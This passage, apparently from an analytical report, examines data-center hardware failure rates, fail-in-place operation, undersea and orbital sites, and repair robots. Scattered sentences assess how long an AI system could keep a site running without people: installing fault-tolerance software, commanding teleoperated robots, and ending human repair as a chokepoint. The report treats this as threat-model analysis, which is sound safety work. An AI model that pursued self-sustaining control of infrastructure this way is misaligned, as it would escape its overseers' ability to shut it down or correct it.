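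Training through a failure makes a replacement server less urgent but doesn't provide one. Without a spare, the run could continue with 11 replicas, but the broken server would idle the 1,023 working servers in its replica until engineers rearranged the job.

### AI agents as repair staff

Most of the software described so far follows fixed procedures, but companies have also begun to use AI agents based on language models to handle faults. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management*, tested a system of such agents on the networks of the Chinese company Baidu, which contain several million transceivers. Simple rules and a prediction model first narrow the millions of links down to a few that look likely to fail. Separate agents then judge the risk, locate the fault, suggest a remedy and diagnose the cause, and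 another agent checks their conclusions against production data.

The agents all use a small language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 1,000 past faults. Over ten weeks of live data, the system had an F1 score of 97.7%, which combines the share of its predicted failures that were real with the share of real failures it predicted. Fault incidents fell by more than 60%. The reduction covered almost all port failures except those from fans, power supplies and crashed devices. People still reviewed critical operations.

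Incidents can fall by 60% without an equal drop in technicians' work. If the system predicts that a transceiver will fail, the operator can prevent an incident by moving traffic off the link and scheduling a replacement, but someone still has to unplug the old module and insert a new one. Su and colleagues count incidents and give no figure for replacements.

Software can fix some faults without anyone touching the hardware. *Astragalus* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that configuration errors caused 35.4% of network incidents at one large cloud provider over five years. The paper's program, which uses a search method instead of a language model, looks for suspicious lines in the settings of network devices. It tries small changes, often borrowed from similar devices, and checks each in a simulator. It repaired 97.5% of the errors planted in a real network's configuration, in 6.93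 seconds on average. It also found valid repairs for seven recent real incidents in under six minutes each. The provider's operators had needed more than ten minutes to locate and repair nearly half of such incidents, and up to five hours for the worst.

General-purpose agents are less reliable on a wider range of faults. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of live faults in cloud systems, agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the faults and fixed between 40.4% and 78.5%, depending on the agent and the language model. Irrelevant background errors made every combination of agent and model worse at diagnosis. They affected repairs less, since an agent could check whether a change had worked and try another. These May 2026 results probably understate what newer models can do.

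*SRE-Marathon* (September 2026) tests agents over long periods with overlapping faults and noisy alerts. Agents often located the fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load grew. For now, a company can more easily trust an AI agent with a narrow class of faults than with a whole site.

### Repairs that can wait

The software steps in this sequence don't seem to need a person permanently. People still investigate many cases of silent corruption, approve critical changes and take over when diagnosis fails. But the investigations involve working with data, and operators choose to require human approval, so an AI system with enough skill and access could do both.

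Automation also reduces the physical work a little. Better diagnosis means that technicians replace fewer healthy parts, and a restart or a corrected setting can save a visit. The larger effect is that repairs become less urgent. When a run cannot continue without a particular server, a failure at night is an emergency, but if a spare is ready, the broken server can wait for the day shift. At Lablup, recovery by hand took from minutes to 53 hours, partly because some failures came at night or on weekends. The median was 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for automatic recovery, although the automatic figure comes from only four recoveries.

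How long a cluster can wait for a repair depends on how many spare servers it has. Lablup's had only three, because its training job needed 60 of its 63 servers. Operators kept suspect servers out of the job by assigning them small tasks, which used up the spares that automatic retries relied on. After one hardware replacement, the software licenses did not carry over to the new GPUs, so the repaired server could not rejoin the cluster. The system retried for hours, but every attempt failed because fewer than 60 servers were available.

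## How long a data center could run without repairs

Spare servers postpone the need for technicians, but a site eventually runs out of spares. Suppose all physical repair at a data center stopped while its power and cooling kept working. (If either one failed, the site would stop much sooner.) Software could still take broken servers out of jobs, but nobody would repair or replace them. How long the site stayed useful would depend on how fast its servers broke and how many a job needed at once.

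### How fast the servers run out

While technicians are making repairs, the share of servers out of service is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) simulated failures in a large cluster with hardware repairs that took three to five days, which they thought might be optimistic for parts in high demand. If 2% of servers fail each month, which is IBM's average, and repairs take four days, about 0.3% are out of service (2% × 4/30). At 5%, the rate in IBM's worst month, the share is about 0.7%.

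If a fraction *f* of the working servers fails each month and none are repaired, (1 − *f*)^*t* of the original servers still work after *t* months. At 2% a month, about 78% still work after a year, and half have failed after about 34 months. At 5%, about 54% still work after a year, and half have failed after 13.5 months.

A data center might run almost normally for the first weeks. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a pool of spare servers equal to about 10% of the cluster. Without repairs, failures would use up a pool of that size in about five months if 2% of servers failed each month, or two months if 5% did.

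A site could also do a lot of computing as its hardware fails. Adding up the working share over all future months gives 1/*f*, so a site losing 2% a month would deliver as much computing as 50 months at full capacity, and one losing 5% a month would deliver as much as 20 months. Much of that computing would come late, when the formula is least reliable.

### Where the formula could go wrong

The calculation assumes that every failure is permanent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that one failure does not change the chance of another.

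Treating failures as permanent fits IBM's figures fairly well. The board that holds the GPUs caused the most crashes, followed by the links between GPUs. Either fault took the GPU system out of the cluster until somebody repaired or replaced it. The most frequent fault, a connection inside the server dropping to a slower speed, does not crash the server, and a reset cleared it at least 95% of the time.

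But the 2% also leaves out damage that doesn't cause a crash. In one case at IBM, a faulty power card made a server reduce the power to its GPUs, which slowed a 768-GPU training job almost threefold. Some network faults can be fixed by reseating a transceiver or wiping dust off a fiber, but without technicians those would become permanent too. In this respect the site would decay faster than the formula predicts.

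A constant failure rate is harder to defend. *Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) models hardware failure as accumulated wear, so a server's chance of surviving another day depends on how long it has run. A new site would lose its defective parts first and then decay slowly for a while, while an old one would decay faster and faster. Operators often buy thousands of identical servers together, so many could wear out at about the same time. Failure rates also vary a lot even without wear. Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 A100 GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time.

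Failures can also share a cause. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a study of computing in space, warns that a defect in one production batch can affect many parts that are supposed to back each other up. A flaw in a firmware image installed on many machines can do the same. Even if such faults don't change the average rate of loss, a site could lose a tenth of its servers in a day instead of over several months. Software can undo a bad update if the machines still respond, but a bad batch of power supplies has to be replaced.

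### When one GPU idles a whole group

The most serious exception to treating GPU failures as independent is in newer racks, where one failure can disrupt the work of many GPUs. In a 72-GPU rack like those at Fairwater, a training job can split each layer of the model across all 72. If one fails, the other 71 are still healthy, but the group can no longer do its share of the calculation in the usual way.

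Arfeen and colleagues estimated how much capacity failures would take from a job on about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 64. If 32 of the GPUs (0.1%) fail, each in a different group, about 2,000 GPUs sit idle, or 6% of the cluster. Their estimates of the loss run as high as nearly 10%.

The same effect speeds up the decay. IBM's rates are for eight-GPU servers, so a 72-GPU group is comparable to nine of them. If losing any one of the nine idled the group, the share of groups still running after *t* months would be (1 − *f*)^(9*t*), where *f* is the monthly failure rate. Half the groups would be idle in under four months at the 2% rate and in about six weeks at 5%.

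| Time without repairs | Servers working, 2% a month | Servers working, 5% a month | Intact 72-GPU groups, 2% a month | Intact 72-GPU groups, 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 95% | 83% | 63% |
| 3 months | 94% | 86% | 58% | 25% |
| 1 year | 78% | 54% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 62% | 29% | 1% | almost none |
| 5 years | 30% | 5% | almost none | almost none |

The right-hand columns are a worst case, because software can keep a damaged group working. Arfeen and colleagues' method lets a group of 64 with two failed GPUs continue as a group of 62. The software divides the layer among the remaining GPUs and gives that copy of the model fewer training examples, so that it finishes each step at the same time as the other copies. It also puts damaged groups in the same copy of the model, so that later failures do less harm.

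In their simulations, throughput fell by about 3% even with many failed GPUs. The loss was under 1% when the rack could supply extra power to speed up the surviving GPUs, but that requires a new rack design. The usual alternative is to keep spare copies, which they estimate would take about 2,500 extra GPUs. With software like this, a site would decay roughly as in the table's left-hand columns. An AI system that managed its own cluster could presumably install this software, since most of the method requires no hardware changes.

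### Training runs and finished models

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates how much training time hardware failures would take up, and its results could be read to mean that broken servers hardly matter. It uses Llama 3's failure rate of one per GPU every 50,000 hours, at which a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint, so saving checkpoints too rarely loses work, but saving them too often wastes time. The best interval is √(2*c*/*gλ*), where *c* is the time one checkpoint takes, *g* the number of GPUs and *λ* the failure rate of each. For Llama 3, this means saving about every four minutes, with a total overhead of about 2% of the training time. If GPUs store checkpoints in one another's memory, saving is so quick that a run like Llama 3's would need about 560 million GPUs before failures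 came as fast as it could save.

The calculation relies on a steady supply of replacements. Epoch AI assumes that a million-GPU cluster, with 125,000 servers, loses 20 servers an hour and takes a day to replace each one, so it needs 480 spares (20 per hour × 24 hours). Even if replacement took several days, less than 1% of servers would be out of service.

If replacement stopped, those 480 spares would last one day at Epoch AI's failure rate and about six days at IBM's average rate. The estimates differ because Epoch AI in effect counts every Llama 3 interruption as a lost server, which comes to nearly 12% of the cluster a month, although most interruptions don't need a repair. At either rate, the analysis shows that failures need not limit the size of a training run as long as somebody keeps replacing the servers.

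A training run that has used up its spares can restart on fewer GPUs, but it then takes longer, and the cluster keeps shrinking. Each copy of the model also needs a full set of healthy GPUs with fast connections between them. A site without repairs could therefore keep training for a while, but only on smaller or slower runs.

Running a finished model is much less demanding than training one. Li and colleagues, at Huawei, ran the large language model DeepSeek V3 on 80 chips. A site with 100,000 such chips could run 1,250 separate copies, and if half the chips failed it could still run 625, each as capable as before. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each month, it would take more than 11 years for the site to have too few for a single copy, and at 2% it would take 29 years. Wear would almost certainly stop the last copy sooner, but an AI system that only had to keep running would need very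 little of the site.

A single copy can also recover from the loss of a chip. Li and colleagues built a system that removes the failed chip and resumes service in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. They assume the chip may never return to service. DeepSeek V3 is partly made up of many smaller networks called "experts", and it uses only a few of them for each word. If a failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the model can keep running without them.

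The team measured the effect of losing experts by switching off the most-used ones on each test. With 1/32 of them gone, the average score over ten benchmark results went from 0.683 to 0.681. With half gone, it fell to 0.542, and the score on a set of school math problems fell from 0.641 to 0.111. The system handles one failed chip at a time. If several servers failed or the network broke, an operator would have to restart the copy of the model on other chips.

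Finished models have trouble with faulty chips that keep running. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that faulty GPUs can process requests incorrectly and produce gibberish. Finding these chips can be slow, and their number would grow as a site aged.

### Leaving broken parts where they are

Data center engineers use the term "fail in place" for continuing to run on the hardware that still works. The idea predates today's AI clusters. *Modelling Resilience in Cloud-Scale Data Centres* (2011) describes leaving failed parts in place and replacing them only occasionally, perhaps a whole rack at once after several of its servers have failed.

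Most cloud companies have instead shut down a server with a hardware fault until a technician repairs it, even if most of the server still works (Lyu, You and colleagues, *Hyrax*, 2023). The Hyrax system keeps such servers in use for customers' virtual machines, which are software computers that share one physical server. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* puts the reduction in repairs from this approach at 60%.

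If the same share of failures left GPU servers usable, IBM's 2% a month would fall to 0.8%, and a site would take about seven years to lose half its servers instead of under three. That is probably too optimistic, because a virtual machine needs only part of a server, while the most common cause of crashes at IBM was the one board that all the server's GPUs depend on. Companies adopted fail in place to save money and cut carbon emissions, and they still expect to replace the hardware eventually.

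### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft has tested a data center that nobody could repair. Project Natick began in 2015 with a single rack that spent 105 days in the Pacific. In 2018 the team filled a steel cylinder holding 864 servers with dry nitrogen and lowered it 117 feet to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, where it stayed for two years. Microsoft envisioned replacing all the servers in such a data center about every five years and taking offline the few that failed early.

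Microsoft's *Project Natick* page reports that its undersea servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reports eight failures among the 855 undersea servers, which is just under 1% in two years, or about 0.04% a month. The land rate would then be around 0.3% a month. At that rate, a site on land that stopped all repairs would take almost two decades to lose half its servers, if they didn't wear out first.

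Natick's failure rate can't be applied to an AI cluster, however, because its servers were ordinary ones without GPUs. IBM's GPU servers failed about six times as often as the land group. Natick's 12 racks also drew 20 kilowatts each, compared with about 136 for a GB300 rack.

The comparison with land is also uncertain. With only eight failures, the true rate could be half or double the measured one. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* asked whether the two groups had similar hardware and workloads, since differences in either would affect the result.

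Microsoft's team suspected that the failure rate was low mainly because the nitrogen was less corrosive than oxygen and no people were there to bump into components. If they were right about the people, maintenance itself causes some of the failures in normal data centers. A site would then lose servers a little more slowly after its technicians left than the formula suggests.

Microsoft ended its underwater data center project, Natick, in 2024. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware, a concern the project's leader had dismissed. The Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial undersea modules off Hainan and added a second, with about 400 servers, in 2025. In current designs, nobody can replace a failed GPU or network switch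 until a ship raises the whole pod.

Teague and colleagues studied whether a country could hide a training run on 100,000 H100 GPUs underwater. They judged the power and cooling manageable and the network the hardest problem, because its optical links need constant reseating, cleaning and swapping. A nitrogen atmosphere might reduce chip failures, but it would not reduce these link faults. A government could install many extra links and servers to compensate for the faults, but Teague and colleagues expect it would still face severe delays. A pod of servers that run models and each handle separate requests would need far fewer of these links than one used for training.

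### Spares and robots in orbit

Technicians would have even more trouble reaching a data center in space. Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked out what it would take to maintain one that supplies its computers with a megawatt, about as much as seven GB300 racks use. The design has ten active spacecraft and one in reserve, with 200 replaceable computing cartridges of 5 kilowatts each. Nobody has flown such a system, so Turyshev assumes that 12% of the cartridges fail each year, or about 1% a month, which is half of IBM's rate.

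At that rate 24 cartridges would fail each year. Storage modules, transceivers, pumps and other parts bring the total to about 70 unplanned replacements. Planned upgrades add 323 to 349 operations, more than four-fifths of all the work. An operator who only wanted to keep the site running could skip many of these, because they replace working equipment before it becomes outdated or wears out.

Spares would have to last through a 180-day resupply delay. On average 12 cartridges would fail in that time, but the number varies, so Turyshev plans for 21 spares to have about a 99% chance of not running out. The reserve spacecraft covers larger losses and could take over within about a day, whereas a replacement from Earth would take half a year.

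Robots would do the repairs. Simple machines would exchange cartridges, as in an automated tape library, and robotic arms would replace pumps and power equipment. A visiting servicing spacecraft would deal with large panels or replace the local robots. This work would take 560-700 robot-hours a year, at most a fifth of what one robot could do. Turyshev still calls for three or four robots, because a lone robot could break down with nothing there to rescue it.

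A larger site would have more operations that its robots could not complete. If they could not complete one in a thousand, a one-megawatt site would have such a case every two or three years, and a one-gigawatt site would have 400 a year. In the design, visiting astronauts would handle the worst of these, such as bent latches and leaks of unknown origin. Under Turyshev's cost assumptions, a permanent crew becomes worthwhile at a size somewhere between several hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

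The individual skills needed for robotic repair are more advanced than complete robot-serviced systems. Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras under control from the ground, and commercial spacecraft have docked with satellites to extend the satellites' lives. Nobody has shown robots making hundreds of repairs a year without help, or repairing one another. Turyshev rates a complete robot-serviced cluster at 2 to 4 on the nine-point scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

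Turyshev also considers an orbital version of fail in place, with no servicing, in which software moves work away from failed hardware until a new spacecraft replaces the old one. At a failure rate of 12% a year, around 55% of the cartridges would still work after five years. But replacing whole spacecraft every four years would mean launching 12.5 tonnes a year per megawatt, ten times the mass of replacement cartridges alone.

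The serviced design also needs regular launches, carrying 5.3 to 9 tonnes of parts and supplies a year for each megawatt. If the launches stopped, the robots could keep working, but at the assumed failure rate the 21 spare cartridges would run out in about ten months.

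## Robots for cables, servers and inspection

The repair robots in Turyshev's orbital data center are still a design, but companies have started to build and test machines for similar work on the ground. Much of the early effort has gone into network links. A large site has so many links that failures are common, and technicians fix the links through a routine of small, repeated tasks.

### How technicians fix a bad link

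*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how link failures are handled in Microsoft's data centers. When a link fails or flaps for the first time, software files a ticket, and a technician usually starts by reseating the transceiver, which works surprisingly often. Even gold contacts can corrode, so reseating may restore the electrical connection. It also forces the transceiver to restart completely.

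If the same link causes another ticket soon afterwards, the technician cleans it. Dirt on the end of a fiber is a common cause of flapping, and its effect can depend on temperature, humidity and vibration, so the fault comes and goes. A fast link may have eight fibers in one cable. The technician has to inspect and clean each of them, as well as the inside of the transceiver. (Some cables leave the factory with transceivers permanently attached, and those skip this step.)

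The technician next replaces the transceivers and, if that doesn't help, the cable. Replacing the cable usually requires laying new fiber along the channels beside and above the racks. If the link still fails, the technician replaces the server's network card, the switch, or one of the switch's line cards, which are modules that hold its ports.

Later steps generally take more work, and technicians often learn the cause only when a step succeeds. A robot that could only reseat transceivers would therefore handle the first visit to most bad links and leave the later visits to people. Hong and colleagues don't report what share of tickets each step closes, so the labor such a robot would save is hard to estimate.

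It could save a lot of time, though. Reseating takes under a minute, but a physical repair at Microsoft usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent, and most of that time must be spent waiting.

Technicians also cause faults. To reach one part, they often have to move the cables in front of it, which can make those cables lose data. Hong and colleagues call this a cascading failure. This risk is one reason operators do little preventive maintenance and mostly leave hardware alone until it breaks. Hong and colleagues suggest that with a gentler robot, an operator who finds several bad transceivers on one switch could reseat all the others during a quiet period.

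### Five levels of automation

The Microsoft team wants software to carry out this routine using robots, without technicians. The team measures progress on a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | Who does the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Technicians, by hand |
| 1 | Operator assistance | Technicians, with automated devices that they operate |
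| 2 | Partial automation | Robots do specialized tasks under supervision or by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance |
| 3 | High automation | Robots do whole tasks from start to finish with limited supervision |
| 4 | Full automation | Robots do every repair without supervision |

People could still oversee a Level 4 site, but they would not need to enter the server halls. Engineers could then pack the equipment more densely, because they would no longer have to leave room for human hands.

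In 2024 Hong and colleagues were experimenting between Levels 2 and 3 and thought that automating an entire data center was many years away. They also expected moving from Level 2 to the higher levels to be easier than reaching Level 2. That seems doubtful, because the repairs left for last would be the awkward ones, such as threading a new cable through a crowded channel.

Level 2 already matters for AI systems because a teleoperated robot takes its commands over a network, so a sufficiently capable program could send them instead of a person.

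### Microsoft's prototypes

The team built two machines. The first has an arm with a slim gripper that slides between cables and gently parts them. It then grips the pull tab on one transceiver, without pressing on the fiber or its connector, and can unplug or reseat the transceiver.

The second machine cleans transceivers and their cables. A technician or the first robot plugs in a transceiver with its cable attached. The machine separates the two, identifies their types with cameras, inspects and cleans them by wet and dry methods until they pass, and reconnects them. This takes a few minutes. Inspecting eight fibers takes less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person can do it. If the machine cannot confirm that the parts are clean, a person has to step in.

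The robots could also carry spare transceivers and swap them for broken ones. Together, the two machines cover reseating, cleaning and part of the replacement step. The team deliberately left out laying new fiber.

Its next paper, *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, deals with the cables that get in the way. A switch can hold up to 96 transceivers, and a rack of switches can have hundreds of cables hanging across one another. The paper describes a robot that photographs the pull tab it needs and works out its shape from five points. The team trained this software on 10,000 artificial pull tabs because strict access rules make it hard to collect images in real data centers.

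The robot then builds a three-dimensional map of the cables. A full map takes a few minutes, and a rougher one of the area around the target takes seconds. A search program plans a path for the gripper that may push cables aside, whereas most planning software treats every object as something to avoid. An attempt counts as successful if the gripper ends up within a millimeter of its target with only the right cable above it, since closing on a neighboring cable could damage that cable.

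Sarantopoulos and colleagues report high success rates in simulation and on a real robot, but only in moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some free space between them. The robot also relied on markers attached to the switch and on a 3D model of it. The team left for later work the densest racks, where ties hold the cables in stiff bundles that cover the ports near the edges.

Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* lists this May 2025 paper and the one from 2024. It sets out the much wider aim of having robots handle hardware from a rack's first assembly to its removal.

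### The case against humanoids

Hong and colleagues argue that people can work in data centers but the buildings aren't designed for them, which weakens the case for humanoid robots. A rack can have up to 52 slots, and lifting heavy equipment out at head height is difficult even for a skilled technician. Human fingers are also poorly suited to the work, because some cables are packed so tightly that technicians find it easier to pull on the cable than to reach the transceiver with a finger.

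The team therefore prefers many small robots, each with a gripper made for its task. Small machines that share parts cost less than one large robot, are easier to repair, can work at any height, and let an operator automate one row of racks at a time.

Turyshev reaches the same conclusion for space. A machine that can move in only a few ways repeats its movements more exactly than a general-purpose arm and is easier to test. Builders also use single-purpose machines, such as the ten 72-ton robots that drive steel piles at a solar site for Meta's Hyperion data center, according to *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026).

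The argument for specialized robots is strongest in the server halls, where the same few tasks recur thousands of times. It is weaker elsewhere on a site, such as in a pump room or loading dock, where there are many different jobs that each come up rarely. Building a special robot for each job would make little sense, so a general-purpose robot would have more of an advantage.

### Tests on the workbench

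Engineers at the chipmaker Analog Devices built a test for one of these recurring tasks, cleaning fiber connectors (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*). They used a board with rows of 3D-printed sockets that imitates the front of a data center switch. A robot arm with a two-finger gripper had to unplug a connector, press it against a cleaning pad and plug it back into the same socket. The team teleoperated the robot to record about 100 demonstrations of each phase, then trained neural networks to imitate them.

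Researchers compared six combinations of cameras and other sensors, with 48 trials each. The best used one camera on the robot's wrist and another that viewed the whole scene. It scored 76%, compared with 36% for the wrist camera alone.

These scores overstate how often the robot finished the job. Each is the number of successful grasps plus successful insertions, divided by 96, so a robot that always grasped the connector but never plugged it back in would score 50%. The best setup's 76% corresponds to 73 successes. All the setups except the wrist camera alone grasped the connector in 88-98% of trials, or 42 to 47 times out of 48, so the best setup made 26 to 31 insertions and finished the job in 54-65% of trials. The same arithmetic gives about 25% for the wrist camera alone.

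The test conditions were also easier than in a data center. All the other sockets were empty because the gripper was not dexterous enough to work among neighboring cables. The cleaning phase never failed, but the robot only had to press the connector firmly enough against the pad, and the test did not include inspecting the fiber.

Small changes also made the robot fail, such as removing a red block that had been in the background during training or rerouting a cable along its arm. The team worked around both problems by cropping the images and using pulleys to hold the robot's cables in place. But the robot remained sensitive to such changes, and the view in a real aisle changes whenever somebody adds a cable.

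Newer research partly fixes this. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a method that splits such tasks in two. An AI model that processes both images and text first finds the target, such as a USB port, and the arm moves close to it. A second network then makes small corrections, based partly on forces measured at the robot's wrist. This network learned by practicing on the real robot, with a person taking over when it got stuck.

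During training, software replaced the background of the camera images with random colors and textures so that the network could not learn to depend on it. In tests on six tasks, the system kept a high success rate when the researchers changed the surroundings or moved the target. The methods they compared it with almost always failed when the surroundings changed. None of the tests used data center equipment, but the method addresses the weakness that the engineers at Analog Devices ran into.

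### Robots that learned to install GPUs

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), a group from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, handed much of the robot training to AI agents in *ENPIRE*. They set up eight workstations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and an AI coding agent. People first helped the agents write programs to reset the scene and judge whether an attempt had succeeded. For the judging, the agents needed only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures.

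After that the agents worked on their own. They read research papers, rewrote the training code, tested it on the robots and studied what went wrong. They also copied useful changes from one another. In one task, the robots had to insert a pin into a hole 4 millimeters wide. One agent with one robot took more than an hour and a half to reach a nearly perfect success rate, while eight such pairs took about 40 minutes.

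In another task, the robots had to insert a GPU into its slot on a motherboard. To repeat the task, they also had to remove the GPU, so an agent wrote a program to find the motherboard, grip the GPU, check the grip by its force and pull the GPU out. The robots thus learned both steps of reseating a GPU. The agents started with written notes from the pin task, and Xiao and colleagues report that the agents reached a high success rate.

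The group's reported 99% success rate is for other tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. It also allows the robot eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot with a 40% chance of success on each would succeed within nine attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.6⁹). The real retries were not independent, because the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong. Xiao and colleagues argue that this ability to recover matters as much as precision, and it would also help in a data center.

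Retries are a minor problem on a workbench, but inside a rack each one is another chance to bend a contact or knock a cable. The group limited how hard its grippers could squeeze, so a misaligned attempt stalls instead of damaging the parts. A GPU on an open motherboard is also easier to reach than one in an AI rack, where a technician would probably swap the whole server tray, with its power, network and cooling connections.

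Even so, the experiment reduced the work of adapting a robot to each new connector or slot, which engineers have usually had to do by hand. People did a limited amount of work at the start of each task, and the AI agents did the rest. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2026, so newer models might need less help.

Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) point out in *ManipulationNet* that robots still do skilled handling mostly in structured settings such as factories, and that good results in simulation often overstate real-world performance. A data center is only partly structured. The racks and ports are where the plans show them, which the Microsoft robot relied on, but the cables hang differently on every switch.

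### Meta's trials in working data centers

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes an August report by the magazine WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on cabling at its data center campus in Altoona, Iowa. More than a year later, the robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision, which puts them at Level 2 on the Microsoft scale.

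At Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on, and a simpler device that presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer. These last two probably save little work in an AI cluster, because operators can already restart most servers over the network.

Other robots have gone beyond trials, and several Meta sites use them to track inventory and move heavy racks. An earlier TechRadar article, *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*, describes Meta's tests of motorized carts for racks of up to 1,500 kilograms, which aimed to prevent staff injuries.

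Even the inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables. Their cameras are grayscale, so they cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one, which would be a serious limit if they were one day used to inspect equipment. They lose working time to recharging, and workers have to move some of them between buildings by hand. Techstrong IT also lists short battery life and tightly packed cables as problems.

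Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, the machines that do the most AI computation.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* presents this as a worry that robots could replace 80% of data center technicians, a much stronger claim. The worker's estimate covers only some roles and depends on the robot working. Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programs to train thousands of electricians, mechanical workers and plumbers a year. The worker and Meta could both be right, since a cable-swapping robot does not do plumbing.

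A robot's slowness may not matter much. Even at the pessimistic estimate of one link failure every 26 minutes, a robot that took ten minutes per failure could keep up if it could reach every rack. Supervision is the bigger problem, because a robot that somebody has to watch saves little of that person's time.

Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

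### When a failed repair breaks something else

A robot's success rate in the laboratory is a poor guide to its performance in a data center unless it also accounts for the damage its failures cause. Suppose a site has 1,000 bad links, a robot tries each one first, and people finish the jobs it fails to complete without breaking anything themselves. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time and its failures do no harm, people have 100 jobs left.

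Now suppose that each failed attempt also breaks a neighboring link. The robot tries to repair those links too, and its failures break more. If *s* is the robot's success rate and *k* is the number of links that each failure breaks, every job creates (1 − *s*) × *k* new jobs on average. The number of jobs left to people, as a share of the original 1,000, is (1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *s*) × *k*).

| Robot's success rate | Failures break nothing | Each failure breaks one link | Each failure breaks three links |
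|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 350 jobs for people | 538 | no limit |
| 90% | 100 | 111 | 143 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 65% row uses the upper estimate for the robot at Analog Devices. If a robot with that success rate broke three links each time it failed, it would create 1.05 new repair jobs per attempt, and faults would keep increasing until someone switched it off. At a 99% success rate, side effects hardly change the result.

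The values of *k* are only illustrations, since Hong and colleagues do not say how often cascading failures happen. A disturbed cable often recovers without a repair, but the brief loss of the link can still stop a training run.

Successful repairs can disturb cables too, whether a person or a robot makes them. A robot with a thin gripper that touches two cables where a hand touches ten might cause fewer faults overall, even if it completed a smaller share of its repairs. Hong and colleagues also want the robot to report in advance which cables it will touch, so that software can move traffic off them first. A technician could do this in principle, but it is hard to predict which cables a hand will brush against.

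Small trials cannot show whether a robot is reliable enough. Xiao and colleagues required 50 successes in a row at inserting pins. A robot that fails 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing in any set of 50 attempts, and the agents could keep trying until it passed. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, a robot would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

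An operator needs success rates of this order to replace technicians, but an AI system that only had to keep a site running could manage with much lower ones. A site that loses 2% of its servers a month without repairs would lose half of them in under three years. If robots could repair 65% of the failures, the loss would fall to 0.7% a month, and losing half would take about eight years. At 90%, it would take about 29 years, longer than the servers would last.

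This assumes that the site never runs out of spare parts and that the robots' failures do no further damage. It also assumes that robots could repair servers as well as they handle connectors on a workbench, which none of these trials has shown. But it suggests that physical repair could stop being a human chokepoint well before robots are as good as technicians.

### Racks built for robots

Engineers can also make the work easier for robots by changing the hardware. Large data centers use tens of different transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch follows a standard, but the end that a person grasps varies in shape, color, material and stiffness. Hong and colleagues had the most difficulty with this variety and the density of the cables. They propose that manufacturers make the parts simpler and more alike.

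A standard pull tab would be a small change, and the cartridges in Turyshev's orbital design take the idea further. In that design, a machine removes a cartridge, puts it in a quarantine box, fetches a replacement and pushes it into place while measuring force and alignment. It then checks the electrical insulation and the cleanliness of the optical connection, tests for leaks or poor thermal contact, and returns the slot to service.

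This procedure avoids most of the difficulties of the job on Earth. There are no loose cables to push aside, every cartridge has the same shape, and the tests at the end catch a bad connection before it causes trouble. The machine also does not have to diagnose the fault inside the cartridge. A site on the ground could use the same approach, but it would have to give up some density or flexibility, and technician labor has so far been cheap enough to make that unattractive to operators.

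A less radical option is to automate wiring changes. Some companies already sell robotic patch panels, which are cabinets that reconnect fibers on command. These could route traffic around a fault that would otherwise need a new cable, though they do not repair the broken link. Hong and colleagues hope that robots will eventually install networks as well as maintain them. Some efficient network layouts have wiring so complicated that nobody builds them today, and robots could make those practical.

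Sites could also swap whole racks, as operators have long considered doing under fail-in-place schemes. Meta's carts can already carry a loaded rack. In an AI data center, someone would still have to disconnect and reconnect the rack's power, fibers and coolant, so automating the swap would require connectors that a machine can operate.

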